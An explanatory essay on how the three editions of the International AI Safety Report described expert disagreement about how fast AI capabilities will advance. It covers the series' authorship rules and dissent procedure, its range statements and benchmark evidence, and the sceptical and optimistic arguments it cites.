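# How the International AI Safety Report represented expert disagreement on the pace of AI progress

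## The report series and how it records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is a series in which independent researchers summarise the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the series. Three editions appeared between May 2024 and February 2026. Experts disagree sharply about how fast AI will improve over the next few years, and each edition describes a wide range of possible speeds without endorsing any forecast.

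Those passages are easier to interpret if the reader knows who wrote them, under what rules, and what contributors could do if they disagreed.

### The commission and the editions

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The nations present, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government (2025). When the UK government announced the guiding principles in February 2024, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one inspiration.

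The first edition, the Interim Report, came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described it as six months' work by 75 experts. In a closing note, he acknowledged that because the work was rushed, the report covered many important issues only briefly or not at all.

The 2025 Report, the first full edition, followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. By then the number of contributors had grown to 96. The writers stopped adding evidence on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results in which a new model, o3, beat all earlier models on several of the field's hardest tests. Bengio (2025) therefore added a Chair's note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers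 finished.

Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the latter two of whom became lead writers of the next edition, argued in their own names that a yearly report would keep running into this problem. Their article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, appeared on the news site Transformer. Their remedy was the Key Update, a short supplement published between full editions. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, is dated 15 October 2025 and covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) records two such supplements since the 2025 Report. The October update is the more relevant one for the pace of progress.

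The 2026 Report appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India later that month (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 Report had covered. They also added scenarios and forecasts, using new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters.

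### Who does what

The division of labour goes back to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document dated 1 February that, despite its title, is a set of principles and procedures. It gives the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, who give direction and support to the writers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton have been senior advisers for all three editions.

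The writing group, which drafts the reports, had 16 members for the Interim Report and more than 30 for the 2026 Report. By then, Bengio had added chapter leads between the lead writers and the rest of the group. Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 Report before a consolidated version went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that companies had been the main driver of recent advances. He let companies review the 2025 Report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft did so. OpenAI became a reviewer in 2026.

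Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel, chaired by Bengio, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Members also share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) as a conduit to the country's AI experts.

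Thirty countries, the EU and the UN sent nominees to the panel for the Interim Report, and the OECD joined them for the 2025 Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries. The United States, which had a Commerce Department official on the panel for both earlier editions, is not among them.

Countries nominated advisers to the panel, but the procedures give no government a vote on the text. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Report that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Publicity for the series can make the panel sound more powerful than it is. An October 2025 announcement, for example, called the Report "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations" (PR Newswire, 2025).

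The secretariat recruits the writers, collates the panel's comments and advises on making the text usable for policymakers. Staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, share this work. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term international host.

### The rules behind a statement about the future

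In all three editions, the experts who wrote the text had full discretion over its content, under the Chair's leadership. Bengio thanked the UK government for agreeing to the scientists' complete independence. No ministry could order a change, so the writers and the Chair are responsible for any vague or alarming passage on the pace of progress.

The writers' task, though, is to synthesise existing research. They do not run their own survey or build their own model of AI progress, so what they can say about the next five years depends on what others have published. Because the field is young, that material is uneven. Bengio admitted in the Interim Report that not all of the sources had been peer reviewed, and listed other signs of quality, such as discussing objections in good faith and describing methods clearly. In the reference lists of both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, an asterisk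 marks work that an AI company published and preprints for which at least half the authors work at one. The asterisk is useful when the subject is how fast the companies' own products will improve.

The writers can still exercise judgement when they synthesise research. Bengio said in his closing note to the Interim Report that he wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are. The 2024 principles, which do not rule out forecasts, also require the writers to say clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community".

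The reports rule out policy recommendations. This matters for the pace of AI because the speed people expect has a lot to do with how urgently they think governments should act. In the 2025 Report, Bengio leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report also set aside how regulation might speed up or slow down development, although both say that it could. Their discussion of pace is therefore mainly about technical prospects.

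The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both include a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any supporting government. The 2026 Report softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Under the older wording, it would be a mistake to quote a sentence about future progress as Bengio's own opinion, even though he approved it. Under the newer wording, he may share the view, but a reader still cannot tell from the text whether he does. The Chair's note on o3 is a partial exception, because Bengio uses the word "myself" when he lists who had thought one of the tests out of reach.

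The disclaimer is also consistent with the contributors' own disagreements. Contributors to the first two editions stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including some about AI capabilities. When the writers report that experts disagree, some of those experts may well be fellow contributors.

### How a panel member could dissent

Under the 2024 procedures, when panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If meetings fail to produce one, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or appendix of the published text.

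The Interim Report has a single page headed "Differing views". It contains two notes, both from panel member Seoighe. One is about the tone of the text and the other is about gaps in its coverage.

Only panel members have this right. The procedures contain nothing similar for the writers or the senior advisers, who include most of the people with published work on AI. A writer who is convinced that progress will stall can't add a signed footnote, and neither can a colleague who thinks the opposite. They can argue for a sentence in the main text, but the result is likely to be "some experts think this, others think that", with no names attached. So the place to look for disagreement about pace is the body of each edition. The dissent page would have told a reader little about it even if every panel member had used it, since each note records one nominee's objection to a draft and doesn't show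 how opinion divides in the field.

The contents pages of the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report have no "Differing views" section. A change of rules cannot explain its absence from the 2025 Report, because the 2024 procedures applied to both stages of the first report, and the 2025 Report was the second stage. The UK government confirms that the writers followed those procedures. A panel member in late 2024 could therefore have recorded a differing view, as Seoighe had in the spring.

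It is less clear which procedure for recording dissent applied to the 2026 Report. The 2024 document called for the procedures to be reviewed and updated before any further reports. Yet the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice last revised in July 2025 while the second full edition was being prepared, still refers readers to principles and procedures under which "dissenting views can be noted". In describing how they produced the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write only that the team considered reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". None of these documents mentions a replacement for the old procedure. It seems to have remained in force, though neither full edition appears to have a separate section for dissenting views.

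The missing section is weak evidence that the panel agreed. Members may have been content, but the Chair may also have persuaded objectors, or members with doubts may have thought a footnote was not worth the trouble.

### The terms

A model counts as general-purpose AI if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. The models behind chatbots qualify, and so does a system that handles many tasks within one field, such as structural biology.

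Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to a possible future AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, though no definition is universally accepted. The term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI", so readers can mistake a remark about improvements in general-purpose AI for a prediction that AGI is close.

Scaling means improving AI by putting more resources into training, mainly computing power and data. The 2025 Report estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the size of training datasets about two and a half times a year. Inference scaling means letting a trained model use more computing power on each problem, for example by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The 2026 Report calls this "inference-time scaling".

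Three more terms describe ways of talking about the future. Say four people are waiting for a friend who is driving over for dinner, and it has begun to snow.

A range statement lists possibilities without indicating which is more likely, as in "She could be here at seven, or at nine, or not tonight at all." A scenario describes one way events might go, with or without a probability, as in "They close the pass, she turns back and takes the valley road, and she gets here at nine." An example of a forecast is "There's a 70 per cent chance she's here by eight." People in the field call a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a stated level of ability a timeline.

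These statements can be checked against events in very different ways. A host who makes 70% forecasts all winter can check whether the friend comes about seven times in ten. The range statement is consistent with whatever the friend does, so it is safe but hard to learn from, though it is still a good reason to cook something that will keep. With the scenario, the host knows to watch for news of the pass.

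The people at the table can also describe each other's opinions. "Three of us expect her by eight and one doesn't" is a small survey of what they believe, and the majority may be wrong if the snow delays her. "Some of us expect her by eight, others don't" leaves out the count, so someone who overheard it could not tell whether the group was evenly split or one person disagreed with the other three.

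## What each edition said about the pace of progress

In May 2024, the Interim Report said that experts "variously support" the possibility of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". It did not count how many experts held each view. The next two editions also gave a range, but they changed the time frame, then the speeds, and also the kind of support they claimed. The wording differs even within a single edition, between the opening pages and the chapter on capabilities, so the table lists the passages separately.

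| Passage | Speeds named | Time frame | Who or what is said to support them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, highlights | a slowdown; extremely rapid progress | none | "some experts" for the first, "other experts" for the second |
| Interim Report, executive summary and section 2.4 | slowly, rapidly, extremely rapidly | "even in the near future" | experts, "variously" |
| 2025 Report, key findings | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | coming months and years | nobody named |
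| 2025 Report, executive summary | slowly, rapidly, extremely rapidly | coming months and years | experts, "variously" |
| 2025 Report, section 1.3 | slowly, rapidly, extremely rapidly | coming months and years | "both expert opinions and available evidence" |
| 2025 Report, Chair's note | pace may "remain high or even accelerate" | none | test results for OpenAI's o3 |
| 2026 Report, executive summary | slow or plateau; continue at current rates; accelerate dramatically | between now and 2030 | nobody named; "plausible", with example causes |
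| 2026 Report, section 1.3 | from incremental or plateauing progress to rapid acceleration | by 2030 | "little expert consensus" on which is likeliest; scenarios from the OECD |

### The Interim Report

The report states the disagreement most starkly in its opening highlights, where it says that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely".

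These two views conflict less than they seem to. For example, a researcher could give a slowdown an 80% chance, progress at about the present pace 15%, and extremely rapid progress 5%. She would hold both views, since she thinks a slowdown is by far most likely and extremely rapid progress is possible. A colleague who gives extremely rapid progress 60% would disagree with her. The phrase "possible or likely" covers them both, so readers can't tell how many experts think extremely rapid progress is likely.

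The highlights also leave out the view that progress will continue at about its current pace. The executive summary proper includes that middle option along with the other two speeds, but it says only that experts "support the possibility of" them. Almost anyone who avoids giving a probability of zero, including the researcher above, would support the possibility of all three. Read literally, the sentence would be true even if every expert gave the same odds. That is clearly not the intended meaning, because the summary says just before it that experts disagree about what to expect.

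The report doesn't define the speeds in either passage and has no term for steady progress, but it repeatedly calls recent progress rapid. It describes a broad scientific consensus that AI capabilities had "progressed rapidly on many tasks" over the previous five years, and gives the example of GPT-2, the best language model of 2019, which could not always count to ten. According to its conclusion, progress "might continue to be rapid". So "rapidly" in the range statement most naturally means "roughly as now", and "extremely rapidly" means faster than that. This reading doesn't fit perfectly, because one heading describes AI as advancing "increasingly rapidly". Under that description, carrying on as before would already involve some speeding up.

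The slow end is similarly ambiguous. If progress fell to half its early-2020s pace, that would be a slowdown, but many people would still call it fast. An expert could therefore agree with the slowdown view in the highlights and also pick "rapidly" from the list in the summary.

Section 2.4, on the coming years, is a little more definite. It forecasts further advances from more computing power, more data and better algorithms, but says only that there is "no agreed methodology" for predicting how quickly they will come. It also acknowledges that the two main positions "are not necessarily incompatible". Sceptics can be right that the systems of 2024 reasoned worse than most people even if, as optimists argue, each generation reasoned better than the one before.

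### The 2025 Report

The next edition, written eight months later by Bengio and a larger group, kept the three speeds and the "variously support" sentence in the executive summary. It changed the time frame from "the near future" to "the coming months and years", which is hardly more precise but does make clear that rapid progress might come within months.

The key findings, which replaced the highlights, omit the two camps and instead state that further advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". This is the report's own account of what might happen and is not attributed to experts. Its "from ... to" wording describes a continuous range, whereas the other passages list three options.

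The boldest claim is in the summary box of section 1.3, on future capabilities, which lists the three speeds and then says: "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories." Expert opinions can support all three because different experts hold different views, but the same body of evidence can't show both that progress will be slow and that it will be extremely rapid. "Support" therefore has to mean something weaker, perhaps that some findings favor each trajectory or that the findings rule out none of them.

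The rest of the section fits the weaker meaning. The report said that developers could probably keep increasing training resources at the current rate until about 2030, but that it was unclear whether this would improve capabilities as fast as it had over the previous decade. It also cited statistical work on past test scores, which suggested that sudden large jumps from new algorithms were unlikely but could not exclude them. In that passage, at least, the evidence for the fastest pace is mostly that it cannot be ruled out.

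Even so, the change matters because, by adding "available evidence", the later edition endorsed the range. A sceptical reader of the Interim Report could treat the range as only an accurate record of what various people believed. The later edition's next sentence says that policymakers "will need to account for these scenarios and their associated risks". This comes fairly close to recommending that governments not plan for only one speed of progress, although the series makes no policy recommendations.

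The 2025 Report also lists questions that researchers broadly agreed it would be useful to answer, starting with how rapidly capabilities will advance and how to measure that progress reliably.

### The Chair's note on o3

Daggers beside the range statement in the key findings and beside the heading of the section 1.3 summary refer back to the Chair's note on o3, which Bengio added after the writing had ended.

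The tests on which o3 beat its predecessors covered programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, according to Bengio, and on some of them it also beat many human experts, though not all. A chart beside the text plots the scores of notable models from June 2023 to December 2024, with the jump to o3 shaded. Its tests include:

- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems
- ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning with partly secret questions
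- the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for elite school students
- SWE-bench, which uses real software engineering problems

The 2026 Report states that the best systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath when the benchmark came out in 2024.

Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough in abstract reasoning, on a test that "many experts, including myself" had until recently believed AI could not yet master. He does not name the test in that sentence, but ARC-AGI is the one labeled as abstract reasoning in the chart. He had underestimated the technology, and it is unusual for the chair of an official assessment to admit such a misjudgment in its opening pages.

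He then wrote that the results are evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". This covers only the upper two of the three speeds in the body of the 2025 Report, but he did not withdraw the slow one. An expert who had been 80% confident of a slowdown could accept o3 as evidence against it, drop to 65%, and still think a slowdown the most likely outcome. The range statements in the body stayed the same, apart from the daggers. Readers of the published volume therefore see a page that leans towards fast progress before they reach a range that favours no speed.

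Bengio attributed the jump to inference scaling, which he thought might help overcome earlier limitations. It makes a model more expensive to use, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. The executive summary had already said that inference scaling "might further accelerate capabilities", based on o1, OpenAI's previous model of this kind. The new scores made that possibility more credible. Bengio also said that the field needed to better understand how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development.

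The note gives most of the reasons to be careful with the o3 results. The scores were early, and the public could not use the model. The chart's caption says that o3 and some other recent models had benefited from better scaffolding (the software that developers build around a model) and from more computation per question. Part of the gap between o3 and the older models therefore comes from the extra computation. Bengio added that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world, especially on open-ended tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

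The note supports the fairly narrow claim that one company had overcome some obstacles sooner than experts had expected, at least on tests with clear right answers. Over the following year, it remained an open question whether this would carry over to messier work.

### The Key Updates

In the foreword to the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio wrote that significant changes in AI can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". Unlike the range statements, this has no slow option. But it describes the present rate of change and is not a prediction. Bengio and colleagues give no range of future speeds in the foreword, highlights or introduction. What they offer is a measurement of the recent past, with several figures that bear on pace:

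- On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of thousands of expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the best models answered about 26% correctly by August 2025. Models from early 2024 had managed less than 5%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best models solved over 60%. The figure had been about 40% in late 2024 and almost zero at the start of that year.
- In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard.
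- The "50% time horizon" had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time.

This edition attributed these gains mainly to new training techniques and to more computing power when models are used. Making models bigger, which had driven earlier progress, mattered less than before, although the four largest training runs to that point all produced models released in 2025. This is close to what Bengio had said o3 might signal.

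Whether progress had sped up, held steady or slowed depends on the metric. The time horizon grew more than sixfold in a year. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 40 percentage points during 2024 and by a little over 20 in the months after that. Percentage points are a poor measure of speed, though, because the remaining problems tend to be the hard ones and no model can score above 100%, so the smaller second gain may not mean that progress slowed.

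The test scores may also overstate the models' abilities. The Key Update cites an analysis in which models' output matched SWE-bench Verified problems word for word by up to 35%, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the questions. In another study, performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Success on realistic workplace tasks was still low. The Key Update called it an open question whether such flaws would limit the models' usefulness, and when or whether new techniques would fix them. Its account of these tests doesn't address future pace more directly than that, and it leaves the outlook about as open as the 2025 Report did.

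The October Key Update kept the older disclaimer wording, "does not represent", but the November Key Update added "necessarily", so the softer wording predates the 2026 Report.

### The 2026 Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February 2026, replaced the earlier three speeds with a new range of outcomes and was the first edition to give the range an end date. It says it is plausible that between then and 2030 progress could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates", or "accelerate dramatically".

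The new wording also compares future progress with the current pace. The older wording allowed for slow, fast or very fast progress, while the new wording allows for progress to slow or stop, continue at its current pace, or speed up. This is more useful to readers who know the current pace. It also clears up the ambiguity of "rapidly", because continuing at the current pace is now a separate option.

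If "rapidly" meant "roughly as now", the old and new lists match fairly well, with one option below the present pace, one level with it and one above. The main addition is the possibility of a plateau, where progress more or less stops, whereas slow progress would still add up over the years. The new list combines slowing and stopping in one option, though the OECD scenarios in the same edition treat them as two. The wording alone can't show whether experts' beliefs had changed.

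The other addition is causes, which give readers something to watch for. Progress could slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, and it could accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Both ideas were in the series from the start, but the second has become more prominent with each edition. In the Interim Report, it appears in the last paragraph of the section on future capabilities, which says only that the effect becomes harder to predict as systems improve. The 2025 Report includes it in the summary box of section 1.3, with the remark that its effect on the pace of progress "has received little study", and again in the Chair's note. The 2026 Report uses it as the example of how progress could accelerate dramatically.

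The new range statement does not mention experts. The report itself calls the outcomes plausible, and section 1.3 says there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". The introduction does say that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without citing a survey there. The two statements are compatible, because experts can agree that AI will improve and disagree about how fast. But the claim about most experts suggests that only a minority expect an immediate plateau, which the range statement does not indicate. That claim says less about a plateau in, say, 2029, since an expert could expect a few more years of improvement and then a halt.

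All three editions quantified growth in AI's inputs, such as computing power, much more readily than the pace of improvement in its capabilities. The 2024 edition projected that, on current trends, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models of 2023. The 2025 edition put that figure at roughly 100 times, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. The 2026 edition gives two figures for 2030, both relative to the largest models at the time of the report. The summary of section 1.3 mentions forecasts of 125-fold growth, while the text a page later says that growth of five times a year would give roughly 3,000-fold. The report doesn't reconcile the two figures, but they may count from different dates, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five.

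"Current rates" has a similar problem. The 2026 Report includes one projection of capabilities assuming the present pace holds: by 2030, AI systems would complete well-defined software tasks that take a human engineer several days. This relies on Kwa and colleagues (2025), who, as Bengio and colleagues report, found that the length of task AI agents can complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every seven months. The October Key Update's figures imply a faster rate, since an increase from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year means doubling roughly every four and a half months.

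The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since one is a trend over six years at a stricter success rate and the other comes from two points a year apart. But both would count as current rates of progress, and the gap between them compounds quickly. After four years, an AI system that can now do half-hour tasks could do tasks of about 58 hours if task length doubles every seven months, or around 800 hours (nearly five months of full-time work) if it doubles every four and a half months.

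An "Updates" passage also revisits the previous range. It says that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the 2025 Report. If that is right, the slow trajectory did not occur in that first year. The evidence cited includes better scientific reasoning and more reliable agents. It also includes wider adoption and unprecedented spending on data centres, which show demand and investment more than how fast the systems improved. The plural "trajectories" leaves it unclear whether progress that year was rapid or extremely rapid, and section 1.3 of the 2025 Report gives no figure that would separate the two.

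## The case for slow progress and the case for fast progress

The range in each edition reflects an argument among researchers that predates the series. The Interim Report sets out both sides in section 2.4, and the 2025 Report covers them again in section 1.3, with newer evidence and nearly the same references. Sceptics think today's methods lack something that more computing power won't supply. Optimists reply that people said much the same about earlier models, and that larger models then did many of the things the earlier ones supposedly couldn't do.

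Both editions cite Melanie Mitchell, Yann LeCun, and Judea Pearl with Dana Mackenzie for the sceptical view. Each edition cites only one paper, by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, for the view that scaling could lead to broadly human-level AI.

### Why progress might be slow

In deep learning, the dominant way of building AI, developers adjust a large neural network until it reproduces patterns in its training data. Sceptics argue that such a system can predict text very well and still lack causal reasoning, common sense and a working model of the world. They think more data and computing power only make the system better at what it already does, so gaining these abilities would require a new idea.

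Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, gives a reason to think the gap is one of kind. In *The Book of Why*, he and Mackenzie arrange questions on a ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as whether a falling barometer means a storm is likely. The next is intervention, such as whether pushing the needle back up would prevent the storm. The top is counterfactuals, such as whether the storm would have come if the sea had been cooler. Records of barometers and storms can show whether the two are associated, but not what pushing the needle would do. Predicting that requires assumptions about what causes what, and Pearl thought the learning systems of the time were limited to the lowest rung.

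This argument is strongest against a system that only observes. Language models learn from text in which people describe what happened when they tried things, and an AI agent can run a program and change the code when it fails. It is still disputed whether this gives a model its own causal understanding or only lets it recall what other people have understood.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with how people misjudge progress. *Why AI Is Harder than We Think* (2021) describes several fallacies behind failed predictions. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell borrows the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree, which brings it closer to the moon but doesn't start it on a way to get there. Another is to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for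 machines, when computers mastered chess long before they could do things a small child does without thinking.

She also tested the claim with Alessandro Palmarini and Arseny Moskvichev by giving GPT-4 grid puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "outside". Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles, while people solved about nine in ten.

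LeCun, a critic from inside the field, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for their work on deep learning, and the three are now split on this question. In a 2018 address on the power and limits of deep learning, he argued that machines would need to learn predictive models of the world, much as infants learn how objects behave by watching them. He expected neural networks to be part of the answer but didn't think making existing ones bigger would be enough.

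The 2025 Report gives an example of the kind of failure these critics have in mind. Researchers trained a model on data that included the statement "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", but the model could not always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" A person who had learned the statement would normally be able to answer the question.

Bengio writes that overcoming the current limits could take many years if it requires a breakthrough, both because breakthroughs have been infrequent and because they take time to have an effect. The Interim Report points out that the field had produced few major conceptual breakthroughs in recent years. Most advanced systems still used the Transformer, a network design from 2017, and no rival had consistently beaten it by a wide margin. After a discovery, engineers must make it work with existing chips and software.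 Some improvements also show their full benefit only in very large training runs, so small experiments can miss them.

The sceptics' claim is mainly about reaching human-level AI, but a system that never gets there could still improve very quickly at writing code. To conclude that progress will be slow in general, a sceptic also has to argue that the skills scaling does improve will soon level off.

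### Why progress might be fast

The optimists start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting the next word fall along a predictable curve as developers add computing power and data. The curve has held while computing power grew by factors of a million to a billion. Researchers found it by observation, so it isn't guaranteed to continue, but in late 2024 Bengio wrote that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown, despite news reports of one.

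As general-purpose systems have become better at prediction, they have also done better on broad tests. One is MATH, whose problems range from primary-school level to international competitions. Systems scored around 5% on it when it was released in 2021. Three years later, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, about the same as a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Scale has also removed some specific limitations. GPT-1 could rarely write a coherent paragraph, but its successors can. Researchers looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, and found some. For instance, when asked to write a familiar phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely to repeat the familiar ending. But on some of these tasks, even larger models improved again. Optimists can fairly argue that the remaining failures may also disappear with scale.

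Both editions cite *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, for the case for fast progress. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, and note that AI already outperforms people in narrow fields such as protein folding. They argue that governments should take seriously the possibility of very capable AI within a decade or two, but don't predict it.

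The case for fast progress rests on efficiency gains and improvements made after the main training, as well as on larger training runs. In language modelling, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in computing power, this has the effect of about twelve times as much computation every year. Developers can improve a model further after the main training by giving it tools or teaching it to work in steps. Bengio cites research in which many such techniques improved results on a given test more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and a few improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

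But the two sources of growth are connected. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have less of it for testing new methods, so efficiency might also improve more slowly.

Another weakness is that the scaling curve measures errors in predicting words, and nobody can reliably predict a model's skills from those errors. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size, which makes it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do. The way researchers score tests may explain part of this suddenness. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%. The share of sums it gets completely right then jumps from 3% to 59%. A researcher who tracked accuracy on each digit would have anticipated the improvement.

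The references are lopsided in two ways. Mitchell, LeCun and Pearl did not contribute to any edition, whereas the Chair, the scientific lead of the first two editions (Sören Mindermann) and several senior advisers co-wrote the optimistic paper. The Interim Report, however, gives the sceptics more space and more references. Several of those references date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Age doesn't weaken an argument about what a method can't do in principle, but readers can learn little about the systems of 2026 from an observation that those of 2018 lacked common sense.

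### Contributors with published positions

Some contributors have taken sides in their own publications. They include Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser; his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group for both full editions; and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, who joined the writing group for the 2026 Report. Their publications don't show who wrote which sentence of the reports, or whether any of the three is among the unnamed experts.

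In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices, which took decades. The two authors expect AI to follow a similar course. Researchers improve the methods, companies then have to build reliable products with them, and other organisations have to change how they work to use those products. Each stage has its own delays, which are longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised forecasts that extend scaling laws into the future, because those laws predict the error in guessing the next word, while users care about what a system can do.

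Davidson studied a process that might avoid many of these delays. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth asked what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI software. Better software would be equivalent to having more and better researchers, who would then improve the software again, and this could continue without new chips. Progress would speed up only if the gains from each round outweighed the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Davidson and Eth thought such acceleration plausible, but took seriously the objection that human and AI researchers alike need computing power to run experiments.

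These positions are partly compatible, because AI companies could make years of progress in months while hospitals were still testing the previous year's product. The disagreement is over whether AI research can proceed mostly inside a data centre. If better systems can come only from long experience with messy work outside one, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow the research too.

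### Whether scaling is enough

The grid puzzles that GPT-4 failed in Mitchell's study have the same format as ARC-AGI, the abstract reasoning test mentioned in the Chair's note on o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the original version.

The foundation also released a harder benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the solver has to act in an unfamiliar environment to work out how it behaves. People can solve every environment. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

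These results are strong evidence against the prediction that this kind of puzzle would stay out of reach for many years. They are weaker evidence that scaling alone is enough because, as Bengio and colleagues note, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One such technique is training models to reason in steps. An optimist can call this a refinement of existing methods, while a sceptic can call it the missing idea but would then have to accept that it arrived quickly.

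The two sides could settle this only if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a new idea. They might choose a failing that sceptics consider fundamental, such as the inability to learn a new skill on the job and keep it. Developers would then keep the method the same and increase the resources over two or three generations of models. If the failing disappeared, scaling would have been enough. If it remained while the models' errors on ordinary text kept falling, the sceptics would have strong support.

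### Whether test scores carry over to real work

By the time of the 2026 Report, the leading models had beaten PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. AI agents could also complete software tasks that take a person half an hour, succeeding 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues caution that these software tasks are tidier than real projects because they don't involve limited resources, missing information or several agents that have to coordinate.

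An 80% success rate per task also means that long projects will often fail. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and any failure ruins it, an agent will finish about 11% of the time. At 99% per task, it would finish about 90% of the time. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes would do better, so recovering from errors may matter as much as raw ability.

The time-horizon measure is also reaching its limit. METR, which runs the studies, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Agents can therefore keep improving without the test showing by how much.

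Adoption offers some evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is easy to misread. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. That delay reflects how hospitals and regulators work, and would exist even if the systems worked perfectly.

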